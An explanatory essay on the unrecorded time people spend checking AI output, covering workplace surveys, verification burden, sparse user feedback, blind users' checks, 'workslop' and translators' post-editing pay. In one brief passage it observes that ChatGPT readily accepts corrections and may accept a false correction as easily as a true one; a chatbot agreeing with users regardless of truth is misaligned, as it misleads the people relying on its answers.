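Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* reports a larger and broader figure of 6.4 hours a week, which respondents said they spent on what Glean calls "botsitting". They also said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week. Glean, which sells an AI platform to businesses, surveyed 6,000 people who work full-time, mostly on computers, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. It gives the survey dates as December 2025 to January 2026.

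Botsitting includes more than checking. Its largest part, at 2.3 hours a week, is giving the AI tool information it lacks, such as which of several files is the latest. Supervising output takes 2.2 hours and debugging mistakes takes 1.7. These last two tasks are the closest to verification labour, and together they take 3.9 hours a week, equal to about 35% of the time saved.

Even that calculation may be misleading, because respondents may already have subtracted the time they spent checking when they estimated how much time AI saved them. If someone's estimate was based on a task that used to take a day and now takes half a day including checking, subtracting the checking time again would count it twice.

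*What Is the AI Rework Tax?* (2026) draws on the technology site Tech.co's monthly survey of 300 owners and chief executives of small and medium-sized businesses. On average, they reported spending about 16 minutes (26% of an hour) reviewing, editing or fact-checking for every hour of AI use.

Tech.co then reports this as 26% of the time that AI saves, which is a different quantity. Sixteen minutes is 13% of the saving if an hour of AI use saves two hours of work, but 53% if it saves half an hour. We can't tell from the survey question which is closer to the truth.

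The three headline figures come from different calculations:

| | Time counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Fixing poor AI output received from others | Time saved by using AI | 37% |
| Glean | Supplying context, supervising, debugging and related work | Time saved by using AI | 58% |
| Tech.co | Reviewing, editing and fact-checking | Time spent using AI | 26% |

The 58% is Glean's 6.4 hours divided by its 11 hours. Glean also reports that botsitting takes up 37% of the time people spend on AI. This matches Workday's 37% only by coincidence, because Glean and Workday count different work and divide it by different totals. The samples differ too, so an average of the three results would have no clear meaning.

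The companies also have a commercial interest in the answers. Glean found that the largest part of botsitting was supplying context, which its product is meant to do. Workday recommends spending more on training and redesigning jobs, which suits its business of selling software to personnel departments. Tech.co may earn a commission when readers buy products through its links. These interests may have influenced what the companies chose to count and how they described it, though they don't make the survey responses false.

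*The Work You Can Stand Behind* explains that another widely quoted figure, one hour and 56 minutes per incident, covers only the time US desk workers spent dealing with poor AI-generated work from colleagues.

In the Tech.co survey, business owners who spent less than five minutes on review per hour of AI use reported the smallest time savings, which goes against the idea that all review is waste. Perhaps their unchecked errors caused more work later, or they used AI for small jobs with little to check and little time to save.

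### When to stop checking

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, argues that checking is hard to limit because it has no clear end (*Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, The Conversation, November 2026). She takes the term "verification burden" from a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems.

People usually know when something they are making is finished, or at least good enough. But someone checking an AI draft has to decide what to check and how, without knowing whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. If they find one, they have to correct it and check again. If they find nothing, they have no visible progress to show and may gradually become less careful. Feigh compares this with airport security screening, where staff are more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare.

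The rule for deciding whether a check is worthwhile also applies to each further check, so in principle users can work out when to stop. Suppose a draft has a 30% chance of containing an error that would waste 120 minutes if missed, and a 15-minute read would find it half the time. The first read saves 18 minutes on average (30% × 50% × 120), more than the 15 it takes. If the user finds nothing, the chance of an error falls to about 18%. A second read would then save about 11 minutes on average, less than the 15 it takes, so the user should stop.

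But if the chance of an error was 50% to begin with, a second read would be worth 20 minutes and the user should do it. Users have to guess when to stop, because few know whether a particular draft has a 30% or a 50% chance of being wrong, and because a second read may work less well than the first if they overlook the same thing twice.

Feigh's argument applies best to reports, plans and other long pieces of writing. Many narrower checks have a clear end, such as dialling a phone extension to see whether an app read it correctly. Checking that a cited article exists also has a clear end, although finding out whether it supports the claim may take much longer. Rewriting an email can be open-ended too.

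People often stop checking because of a deadline. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of AI use in hackathons (events where teams build software in a short time), found that checking competed for time with building, debugging and presenting, and seemed to be among the first things people cut. If so, the time people spend checking may reflect how much time they had more than how much checking the work needed.

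### Does checking cancel out the gains?

Wilkins (2026) goes further than Feigh in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, a Futurism article based on Feigh's essay. Wilkins concludes that AI is more trouble than it is worth, and the article's full headline says that errors are erasing any productivity gains. Feigh writes only that checking often offsets the gains, and says that the research does not establish a universal verification "tax".

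Her essay overstates one piece of evidence. She writes that completion times in METR's first trial rose "when a verification step was included", but the trial added no such step, and developers decided for themselves how much to check. She also cites the 19% slowdown without mentioning METR's later results.

The best test of the claim is a trial that times a task from start to finish, because the total includes any checking people do before handing in their work. Several such trials found that AI saved time. Becker and colleagues list one in which programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI, and another in which programmers at a large company completed coding tasks 21% faster. However, Mozannar and colleagues cite a smaller trial, with 24 participants, that found no significant difference.

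These trials probably made checking easier than it is in many jobs. The web server had to pass a set of automatic tests, so the programmers could find out quickly whether their code worked. It was also a small, new program, whereas METR's developers were working on projects averaging over a million lines of code, which they knew well and the AI did not. The two results are compatible, because the web server would have taken a long time to write by hand and was quick to check, while METR's developers could do their work quickly by hand and had to check the AI's code against high standards.

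Other trials found that programmers produced between 26% and 55% more when they had access to AI. This is weaker evidence of a net saving, because the researchers used measures of output such as lines of code or changes submitted. Programmers can increase both without achieving more, and somebody has to review the additional code.

Feigh accepts that economists have found productivity gains in office work outside programming. She also cites a study in which consultants who used AI outside their area of expertise were more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. Someone in that position may finish early and record a time saving, while the error harms whoever relies on the result.

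Taken at face value, even the business surveys' figures contradict the claim that checking generally cancels the time AI saves. Workday's respondents would keep 63% of the time they saved, and Glean's would keep 4.6 of their 11 hours. The evidence fits the narrower claim that checking reduces the savings, and can turn them into losses for people who are already fast at the task or when errors are hard to find.

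A fuller test would follow the work beyond the first user. *AI Debt* argues that organisations should measure the effects of AI across a whole process rather than by the time each user saves. This could reveal savings as well as losses. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated materials for a university course, points out that having a tutor check them takes less time per student in larger courses. If a tutor spends an hour checking a handout for 200 students, that is 18 seconds per student. If each student spent 15 minutes checking it instead, they would spend 50 hours in total.

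The study also recommends that teachers log the checking time and the number of changes for each item. This log would record C directly and give some idea of r, whereas people now have to estimate this work from memory.

### Checking at home and by disabled people

All of these estimates concern paid work or tasks set by researchers. Hardly anyone has measured how long people spend checking AI answers about a recipe, a rash or a child's homework. In their US survey, Kelley and colleagues asked people why and how they check, but not how long it takes.

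Someone who made ten two-minute checks a day would spend about 120 hours a year on them. This figure is only an illustration, and most people may spend far less time checking. A time-use diary could help estimate the actual time, although people would have to notice the checks they make out of habit.

Disabled people may have the most to report in such a diary, yet the studies of blind users describe their methods and errors in far more detail than the time they spend checking. The grocery experiment timed only how long people took to decide whether a label was right. It left out photographing the item, and participants had no reason to call a relative or wait for a passer-by. The shopper who could spend six minutes looking for a barcode gives a better idea of what a check can involve, but this is one person's account.

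Deciding what to count is also difficult. Asking about the vending machine took only seconds, but the wait for a suitable moment might count too. When someone calls a sighted volunteer, the check also takes the volunteer's time.

The formula for net savings may not work in these cases, because it compares using AI with doing the task by hand. A blind person often has no way to find out alone what is in a photograph, so there is no figure to use for H. Without AI, they might wait until the evening to ask a relative, or never find out. A description that takes one minute to get and ten to check could still be well worth having.

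## Why does the checking go unrecorded?

Users do much of their checking outside the AI tool, and they seldom report the errors they find. Other records, such as productivity figures and accuracy tests, don't measure this work. A silent correction, in which a user fixes an error without anyone else learning of it, may therefore leave no trace.

Alharbi and colleagues describe a case in which Seeing AI read out a paperwork deadline of "10/01", meaning January 10th, as October 1st. Suppose the user remembers an email about the same paperwork, spends three minutes finding it, hears the right date and puts it in the calendar. A record of this check might appear in the app's logs, feedback sent through the app, the employer's productivity figures, the developer's accuracy tests or a public incident report.

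### The app's logs

At most, the app's log would contain the photograph, the text it produced and the time. It would not contain anything the user did outside the app, such as opening the email, calling a relative, searching the web or scanning the page with a second app. If the user scanned the page again to make sure, the log would show two scans, and a developer who measured success by the number of scans would count the second as extra use.

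Chatbot logs record more of this checking, because people type some of their doubts into the chat. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of skilled AI use in 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. It could observe only 11 of the 24 habits on its list, because the other 13 happen outside the chat.

When Claude produced a document, a program or similar output, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation. Anthropic suggests that polished output may discourage questions. But it also points out that users may have run the code, shown the draft to a colleague or compared a claim with what they already knew, none of which the conversation log would record.

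The end of a conversation is just as ambiguous, because users may leave whether or not they are satisfied. Only 1.25% of user messages in the data behind *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a paper on training models from conversations, contain positive feedback, because satisfied users often just leave. For *Feedback by Design* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 chatbot users, who described responding to poor results by starting a new chat, trying another company's model or finishing the work themselves. One said it was quicker to accept a poor reply and "fix it manually" than to keep prompting.

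### The feedback button

A thumbs-down would at least alert the developer to a problem with the deadline. But few people use such buttons. Over nine weeks of chats with an internal coding assistant, 372 Google programmers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6% (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025, *Scalable User Feedback via Implicit Sentiment in Developer Prompts*). *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of users give this kind of feedback.

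People also comment on answers in the chat itself. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in 3.89% of them, often as vague as "wrong". These percentages are shares of turns, users or conversations, so they aren't directly comparable, but all are low.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of ratings in samples of Claude feedback from October and November 2024 were thumbs-up, but warns that people who rate answers may differ from other users. Even a thumbs-down doesn't by itself show what was wrong, how the user found out or how long that took.

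### The employer's productivity figures

The employer would see that the paperwork arrived on time. It would see the same if the app had read the date correctly.

Some employers also measure AI use directly. Microsoft offers companies an estimate of "Copilot assisted hours", which it calculates by multiplying employees' actions in its Copilot assistant by fixed amounts of time. Microsoft's *How we measure the value of AI at work* explains that each use of Copilot to find a file or create something such as a slide deck counts for six minutes. Companies can convert the hours into money at a default rate of $72 an hour.

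An employee who gets the wrong file and asks again could therefore add 12 minutes and $14.40 to the total, unless Microsoft filters out repeated requests. Microsoft mentions no deduction for checking or repairs in its description of the metric. It does call the metric a general estimate, and thinks the figure for creating things probably undercounts the time saved.

Researchers who estimate time savings from chat logs have a similar problem. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations had taken and how long they would have taken without AI. Its estimates put the average task at about 90 minutes without AI and implied a time saving of 80%. Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't count the time users spent outside the chat, including on checking the answer.

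A saving of 80% would cut a 90-minute task to 18 minutes. If the user then spent 15 minutes checking the result elsewhere, the saving would be 63%. Leaving out this time also affects larger estimates, because Anthropic used the task savings to calculate that current AI could add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. The company notes that controlled trials have typically found smaller savings. Possible reasons include uncounted work on the output and the trials' use of older models.

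### The developer's accuracy tests

Developers test their tools on examples with known answers, so they can find errors that no user reports. But what they find depends on which examples they choose and what they count as an error. If the software had read the deadline "10/01" correctly but converted it to the wrong month, a developer who measured only the share of characters read correctly would have missed the error.

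Alharbi and colleagues cite research showing that image recognition systems are much less accurate when blind people use them, because developers have mostly trained the systems on sighted people's pictures. A high score on well-framed photographs may therefore hide many of the errors that blind users have to catch.

Developers often ask another language model to judge which of two open-ended answers is better. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether such a judge recognises the value of a user's correction. They planted four types of error in answers to 500 difficult questions, making 2,000 flawed answers. One type removed an essential detail, so that a database command for deleting inactive accounts, for example, could delete every account.

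Two models then revised the answers, with and without a simulated comment from a user. The larger model fixed 86.3% of the errors without the comment and 95.6% with it. For the smaller model, the figures were 42.7% and 77.9%. Comments from 1,000 real conversations also raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%.

The researchers then looked at cases where only the revision based on the user's comment had fixed the problem. In the real conversations, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A developer who trusted the judge might conclude that the users' comments were useless.

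However, the 34% figure is less certain than it looks, because the researchers used a model to decide which revisions fixed the problem, and in the real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with a human's (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The planted errors provide firmer evidence, because agreement there was 0.81. In those tests, the judge chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller one, so it often missed real improvements.

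### Public incident reports

Public databases of AI incidents collect cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Nobody is likely to submit a misread deadline that took a user three minutes to correct. If the user had missed the deadline and lost their job, a journalist might have written about it, and the case might have been added to a database.

Incident reports mostly cover errors that users did not catch in time. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2023 news report about a lawyer who used ChatGPT and presented invented cases in court. If a lawyer finds the invented cases before the hearing, the tool has made the same error, but there is no incident to report. Incident counts also can't show how often a tool is wrong, because nobody knows how many correct answers it gave.

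### From 80 errors to five reports

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 80 are wrong. Users make 400 checks, catch 50 of the errors and report five to the developer.

| | Number | Share of all answers | Who knows about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 8% | Nobody knows about all of them |
| Errors that users catch | 50 | 5% | The users who caught them |
| Errors that users report | 5 | 0.5% | Those users and the developer |

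A developer who relied on reports would see an error rate of 0.5%, a sixteenth of the true rate. These numbers are invented, but five reports may be an overestimate, because the Google programmers rated only about six turns in 1,000, including positive ratings.

At two minutes each, the 400 checks take 13 hours and 20 minutes. That is 16 minutes for each error caught, and two hours and 40 minutes for each one reported. Only 50 of the checks found an error, so even a complete record of corrections would cover 100 minutes of checking. The other 350 checks, which took more than 11 hours, would go unrecorded.

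The developer could estimate the number of errors by multiplying the reports by 16 if the ratio of errors to reports stayed the same, but it probably won't. Suppose a new version makes 40 errors, half as many as before. Users still catch the same proportion, 25 errors, but a more visible feedback button doubles the share of caught errors they report from 10% to 20%. The developer again receives five reports and sees no improvement.

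Reports can also fall to zero while errors remain. If the developer prevented all 50 errors that users had caught, users would have nothing to report, but 30 in every 1,000 answers would still be wrong.

### Why users don't report errors

Sending a report can take longer than the check did. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues said they had to open the app, find the feedback option and get out a Bluetooth keyboard, because typing on the phone's screen would be too slow and dictation would get something wrong. They would rather do a paid interview or survey. Another participant pointed out that some blind people have other disabilities and use communication aids instead of typing, which developers should consider when designing a feedback form.

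Asking for feedback after every answer would make the option easier to find, but people would soon tire of the requests. One participant was happy to rate calls with Be My Eyes volunteers and thought frequent ratings might help keep volunteers accountable. But this participant used Seeing AI so often that a request after every scan "would drive me crazy". They also couldn't see how ratings would hold an automated app accountable, and a user who keeps running into the same bug would have to keep reporting it. Another participant suggested a small pop-up that people could skip.

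Participants also wanted developers to explain what they did with feedback. Sending a report takes a user's time and mostly helps other people, so a user who never hears whether a report led to a change has little reason to send another.

Sighted users face some of the same obstacles. Five of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed had little experience using chatbots for complex tasks, and some of them did not know that they could give feedback. More experienced users often knew that an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why. Others had told a chatbot about a mistake and received an apology, then the same answer again. In a second study of 20 people, participants gave more and better feedback when the researchers added features to help them, so the tool's design is at least part of the problem.

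### Correcting the chat

Some users do report errors. The participant who had dialled a phone extension and reached the school counsellor went back to Be My AI and typed that the number was wrong, and the app replied with an apology. The participant liked making such corrections because "as a user I have the power to improve it", and believed that AI tools had potential and were worth helping.

The apology didn't show that the model had learned anything. A correction typed into a chat becomes part of the text the model uses for the rest of that conversation. It usually affects other people's answers only if the developer later trains or tests a model on the conversation. The participant may still have helped, but couldn't tell from the reply.

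Another participant had less success correcting an error, even within the conversation. They photographed themselves on a nature trail, and Be My AI described their white cane as a hiking pole. They asked whether it was "a hiking pole or a blind cane or a white cane", and the app still called it a hiking pole. The participant was used to ChatGPT, which readily accepted corrections, and wasn't sure how to correct Be My AI.

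ChatGPT's readiness to agree is not clearly better, since a chatbot may accept a false correction as easily as a true one. The two conversations would also look different to a developer. The first includes a plain statement that the number was wrong but doesn't include the right one. The second contains only a question, which someone reading the log might take for curiosity.

### What developers do with feedback

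Developers do use some of the feedback they get. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* names OpenAI as a company that uses ratings to improve its models. Anthropic keeps rated Claude conversations, including the messages before the rating, longer than ordinary ones. *Who's in Charge?* used these rated conversations to study how patterns that might disempower users changed over time. When Be My Eyes announced Be My AI, it asked people to keep sharing good and bad experiences so it could improve the tool.

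These purposes are too general for the person with the white cane to learn from them whether anybody had read the conversation. In the US survey by Kelley and colleagues, people liked being told that they could flag bad results and that feedback helps to improve AI. The researchers recommend reminding users of this and see an opportunity for companies to be open about how they use the feedback. That seems sensible, although it may not lead people to send more reports.

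### What logs can reveal

Developers can learn about some errors without asking for a rating, because users often respond to a bad answer by rephrasing their request or writing "that didn't work". Nam and colleagues used a language model to rate the tone of the Google programmers' messages and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the programmers had rated. Most of the signals were negative. When people checked a sample of the labels, they agreed with 85% of the negative ones.

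About a third of the conversations contained only one request, so they had no later message to analyse. A user's tone is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is wrong.

Corrections may be much more common than these figures suggest. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations from two public collections and labelled every user message after the first. They counted explicit corrections, praise, rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback. By this definition, more than half of users' messages later in the conversations contained feedback. This is far above the 3.89% cited by Sharma and colleagues, partly because it is a share of later messages rather than of whole conversations. Many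 of the 109 conversations also came from a set that earlier researchers had chosen because it contained feedback.

These messages are hard for software to pick out. The language model that Liu and colleagues used found only about 36% of the feedback they had labelled by hand, and about 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Training a model on the content of users' complaints improved its results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

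A follow-up message may also reflect a change of mind. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe, then says it should be vegan. The first recipe wasn't wrong, and the next person to ask may not want a vegan one. When the researchers had a model sort real feedback, it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

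Edit records can capture some of this checking when people work on the output in the program that produced it. Developers of coding tools have often counted accepted suggestions, but in Mozannar and colleagues' recordings of programmers using Copilot, they often accepted a suggestion before checking it. A log that included later edits would show many corrections that this count misses, but not why a programmer made an edit or how long they spent reading code they left unchanged.

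### The cost of recording more

More detailed records would show more of this checking, but they would also expose more of people's lives. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* investigates mouse movements and eye tracking as ways to learn which answers people prefer. Companies could already collect mouse movements on a large scale. Eye tracking might show that someone reread a doubtful sentence, but it would also show the company what else caught their attention.

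A complete record of how a blind person checks an app's output could include photographs of their letters, medicine and the inside of their home. It might also include a phone call to a relative who never agreed to let the app's developer listen. The developer would learn how the user caught an error, but many people would reasonably refuse to give up that much privacy.

At work, employees may have less chance to refuse. Google automatically collected the logs that Nam and colleagues used, and the researchers calculated an average tone for each programmer. Programmers with more negative scores were slightly less likely to keep using the assistant. The researchers suggest using such scores to find and interview the most frustrated users, which could help improve the tool. But a manager could use the same scores to identify staff who complain about it, which would make the record more intrusive.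 Staff who knew this might keep their doubts out of the chat, and the record would then be less complete.

Companies can limit these risks. Anthropic studied user habits with a tool that condenses conversations into general summaries, and Microsoft lets companies set a minimum group size for the figures in its Copilot report. Both measures protect individuals better than listing names and scores would, although an employer could set a low minimum.

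Developers can estimate how often a tool is wrong without watching everyone who uses it. If independent checkers examined 1,000 randomly chosen answers and found 80 errors, the developer could be fairly confident that the true rate was between about 6% and 10%. The developer would need permission to use the answers, and sometimes the user's help as well. For example, a checker who had only a photograph of "10/01" couldn't tell whether the paperwork was due in January or October.

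## Who does the checking, and who is paid for it?

Users do most of the checking of AI output, and few of them get paid for it. They also pass some of it on to relatives, volunteers and colleagues. Some people, especially translators, are paid to correct machine output, but common ways of setting their pay leave out part of the checking.

### A survey in Kenya and Nigeria

Some users have more to check than others, because AI tools work less well for some languages, places and subjects. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria. They use "alignment debt" to mean the extra work that falls on users when a tool doesn't suit their language, culture, internet connection, need for reliable information or way of asking questions.

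The measure comes from a single question that asked people to tick their problems and concerns with AI tools. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds of burden and could classify 385 people.

| Burden | Problems people ticked | Share of the 385 |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | Misunderstands accent or language, lacks cultural awareness, is biased, seems judgemental or rude | 51.9% |
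| Infrastructural | Needs a stronger internet signal, takes too long to load | 43.1% |
| Epistemic (reliability) | Gives wrong answers, spreads misinformation, doesn't show sources or reasoning | 33.8% |
| Interaction | Trouble with writing prompts or being understood | 14.0% |

About a third of people had more than one kind of burden. Complaints about reliability were more often about missing sources or reasoning (19.0%) than about wrong answers (9.2%) or misinformation (8.8%). All 385 people had at least one burden because the researchers left out the 26 who had ticked only privacy or "other".

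Of all 411 respondents, 84.6% said they compared AI output with an outside source, most often Google. This was more common among people who complained about reliability (91.5%) than among those who didn't (80.8%). Doubt may lead people to check, as Oyemike and colleagues suppose, but the figures would look the same if people complained about reliability because they checked more and so found more errors.

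A poor connection can stop people from checking even when they have doubts. A chatbot's answer is usually short text, but confirming it may mean running a search and opening several web pages, each of which uses mobile data and may stall. Someone who loses the signal after reading the answer still has it but can't check it. A bad connection raises c, the cost of the check in the rule for when a check is worthwhile, without making the answer any more likely to be right.

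The survey only slightly supports this explanation. Among people with connection problems, 80.7% checked, compared with 87.2% of the others, and this gap could easily be due to chance. Oyemike and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that these users check less. A stronger test would need people with worse connections, who were unlikely to see the survey's advertisement on social media and fill in its online questionnaire.

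People with more kinds of burden consulted more sources, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.147). The average rose from 1.48 sources for people with one burden to 3.50 for people with all four, but only six people had all four, and two of them didn't check at all. In the groups with one, two or three burdens, the typical person used a single source. Some of the correlation may also come from how people fill in questionnaires, since someone who ticks many boxes in one list may tick many in the next.

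All of this is self-reported, and people may overstate how careful they are. The sample was also young and well educated: 95% were under 35 and about 85% had been to college or university. Oyemike and colleagues think that older or less educated users would have heavier burdens, which is plausible. They had no comparison group in a richer country, so they can't tell from their data whether Kenyans and Nigerians check more than, say, Americans. The evidence for a heavier load comes mainly from other research they cite, which found that AI systems do worse with African languages and accents.

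### Checks that need somebody else

Relatives and Be My Eyes volunteers are unpaid when they confirm an app's description for a blind person. The paratransit driver told a passenger the colour of their shirt while at work, so the transport service unknowingly paid for those few seconds. Aira users pay for the agent's time and also spend their own time on the call.

Sixteen of the 26 people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed used Aira, but not everyone can pay for such a service or has a relative nearby to help. Someone who wants to check a Korean letter needs a helper who reads Korean. The people whose languages the apps handled worst could therefore also have the fewest helpers to choose from.

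A blind person can be working the whole time a sighted person is helping them. One participant described filling in a form with a sighted person as a conversation, in which they wouldn't let the other person simply take charge. Another, when told something was blue, would ask whether it was dark blue or light blue.

### Work that colleagues have to finish

When a worker doesn't check AI output, the person who receives it may have to. In September 2025, researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford University gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking or make corrections. BetterUp says they surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers that August and September.

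About 40% of respondents had received workslop in the previous month, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Most often it came from colleagues at the same level (40%), but 18% came from staff to their managers and 16% from managers to their staff. An employee who gets a bad draft from the boss may find it safer to fix it quietly than to send it back, as a manager could.

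BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% of employees who receive workslop. If it applied to everyone, the annual cost would be more than $22 million. The $9 million averages about $75 a month across all employees.

Much of this cost would exist without AI. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) notes that employees were producing poor memos, slides and emails long before AI. AB Magazine's *Stop the workslop* quotes BetterUp scientist Alex Liebscher as saying that employees spend nearly two hours on each instance, about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. On that basis, AI would account for only about a sixth of the time, reducing the $186 to around $32 and the $9 million to about $1.6 million.

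That calculation assumes the sender would have produced the same number of poor documents by hand. If AI lets someone send three in the time it used to take to write one, the full two hours for each of the two extra documents should count against AI. The survey figures don't show how often this happens, and the 20 minutes is the difference between what happened and what respondents imagine would have happened.

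Many recipients also send workslop. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), a follow-up analysis of the same survey, reports that 53% of respondents admitted sending colleagues AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality at least some of the time. One in ten said this was true of at least half the AI-generated work they sent. The main reason people gave was having too much to do, and 41% said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions. One vice president described a huge mandate to use AI with no explanation of what good AI output would look like.

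An overworked employee can save an hour by passing on an unchecked draft that takes a colleague nearly two hours to deal with. The company loses time, but the sender's figures improve. Niederhoffer and colleagues blame management more than laziness. They found that people who felt competent and in control when using AI were half as likely to produce workslop, and they say trust within a team reduces it by 61%. These are associations in a survey, so they don't show that training or team-building would have the same effect. BetterUp sells coaching, so it has an interest in the conclusion that they would.

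The recipients described harms other than lost time. A researcher felt "gaslit" after a manager put their findings into ChatGPT, which returned incorrect results and a discussion full of jargon. An engineer left a company at two days' notice because colleagues' AI-written code had created so many serious bugs. The burden can also fall on people outside the organisation. Health workers complained to the researchers about long AI-generated reports in which patients had diagnosed themselves from their fitness tracker data.

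Later surveys suggest the problem extends beyond the United States. By March 2026 BetterUp and Stanford had surveyed nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. In Canada, 44% of desk workers had received workslop in the past month and 55% admitted sending it. Because these figures are for another country, they don't show whether workslop has become more common. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) describes two further articles, which argue that poor AI output builds up in a company's records and makes its shared knowledge less reliable. The article also cites a cost of $9 million a year, the same as BetterUp's 2025 estimate, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement.

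Tobias Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, reportedly thinks AI helps employees produce more work, but of such low quality that their colleagues spend more time fixing it (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*).

### When correction is the job

Translators were being paid to correct machine output before most people had used a chatbot. In this work, called post-editing, a machine translates the text first, and a translator then checks the result against the original and corrects it. Clients usually pay less for post-editing than for translation from scratch because they assume it takes less time.

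How a client calculates the fee determines who bears the cost of correcting a bad machine translation. *What the Harm?* (2024), a study of gender bias, gives an example from English to Italian, where correcting the machine's output took more effort when the text was about women. In its comparison of two payment methods, the client bears the cost of that extra effort when the fee depends on how much the translator changes, but under a fixed rate per word the translator does the extra work unpaid.

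The study uses a full rate of €0.09 per word for translation and 35% of that for post-editing. A 1,000-word text would earn the translator €90 if translated from scratch and €31.50 if post-edited. Suppose translating it takes three hours, which works out to €30 an hour. To earn as much per hour from post-editing, the translator would have to finish in 63 minutes. If a careful comparison with the original takes 90 minutes, they earn €21 an hour. They can get back to €30 by checking less, and the client may not notice.

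Paying translators by how much they edit leaves a different gap, because it doesn't count the work of checking a sentence against the original and finding it correct. The better the machine translation, the less the translator earns for reading it, even though the reading takes nearly as long. *Bad Data, Good Insights* describes an informal LinkedIn poll on what translators should be paid for confirming that a machine translation is already right. Of the 183 respondents, 70% chose more than 60% of the full rate, and the most common answer was 81% to 100%. The poll probably attracted more translators than clients, so it is better evidence of what translators want than of what the work is worth.

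A client can also pay for the time that checking takes. Translated's *Fair rate policy* describes how the translation company bases its rates on "time to edit", the average time professional translators need to check and correct each word. This includes the time they spend understanding a passage and thinking about it, so it should cover checks that find no errors. A rate based on an average will still underpay a translator who gets an unusually difficult text.

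Evidence on what translators earn from post-editing is patchier. AI Directory's *AI tools changing translation work, cutting demand for humans* summarises interviews by the Financial Times in which a subtitle translator said an agency had cut pay from about $5 per minute of video to $1.50 after switching to post-editing. To earn as much per hour as before, that translator would have to post-edit in less than a third of the time translating took. A translator of legal and academic texts said rates per word had fallen by about half. A second-hand report of a few people's experience can't establish a typical rate.

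Translators who do more post-editing see their pay as less fair and report less control at work and lower wellbeing, according to *Translators' work-related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025). Yet they enjoy post-editing more than translators who do less of it, perhaps because people who like it take on more of it, or because people come to like it with practice. This makes it harder to attribute their complaints to a dislike of machines. ITI (2026), the British professional body for translators and interpreters, also links low wellbeing to the conditions of post-editing. It reports that translators with unclear rates and little control over how the work is organised were more likely to consider leaving the profession.

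Post-editing can also have a value that the fee doesn't cover. Each correction pairs a machine's error with a professional's repair, which is useful for training the next system. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) argues that translators get almost nothing in money or data rights for this contribution. The argument is strongest where the client trains on the corrections, because corrections that nobody reuses don't contribute to training.

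Other freelancers are finding work repairing AI output. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that clients on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, hire people to turn AI-generated code into working websites and to improve machine translations. Recruiting Headlines' *Hiring in Quality, Project Management up as Companies Address AI Quality Gaps* reports that translation services on Upwork rose 29% in one month, and attributes the rise mainly to companies adding human oversight of AI output. One month is a short period, and growth in hiring doesn't show what the new jobs pay.

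More demand for repairs does not necessarily mean better pay for skill. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, analysed Upwork contracts from before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, in the work most exposed to AI, freelancers' skills and experience mattered less for getting hired, and price mattered more. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the hiring advantage of freelancers with stronger profiles had shrunk by 10.3% by early 2026, and cheaper freelancers in the most exposed jobs won 7.9% more contracts.

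These results cover AI-exposed work in general, not just repair jobs, and the researchers can't tell why any one client chose a cheaper freelancer. But some clients may be hiring the cheapest person to finish a job because they think AI has done the hard part. That would be worrying, because finding an error that looks plausible can take more knowledge than writing the draft would have.

### A cost that the price leaves out

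The price of an AI tool doesn't include the time its users spend checking. A user's full monthly cost is

P + n × t × w

where

- P is the price of the tool;
- n is the number of checks the user makes;
- t is the time each check takes;
- w is what the user's time is worth.

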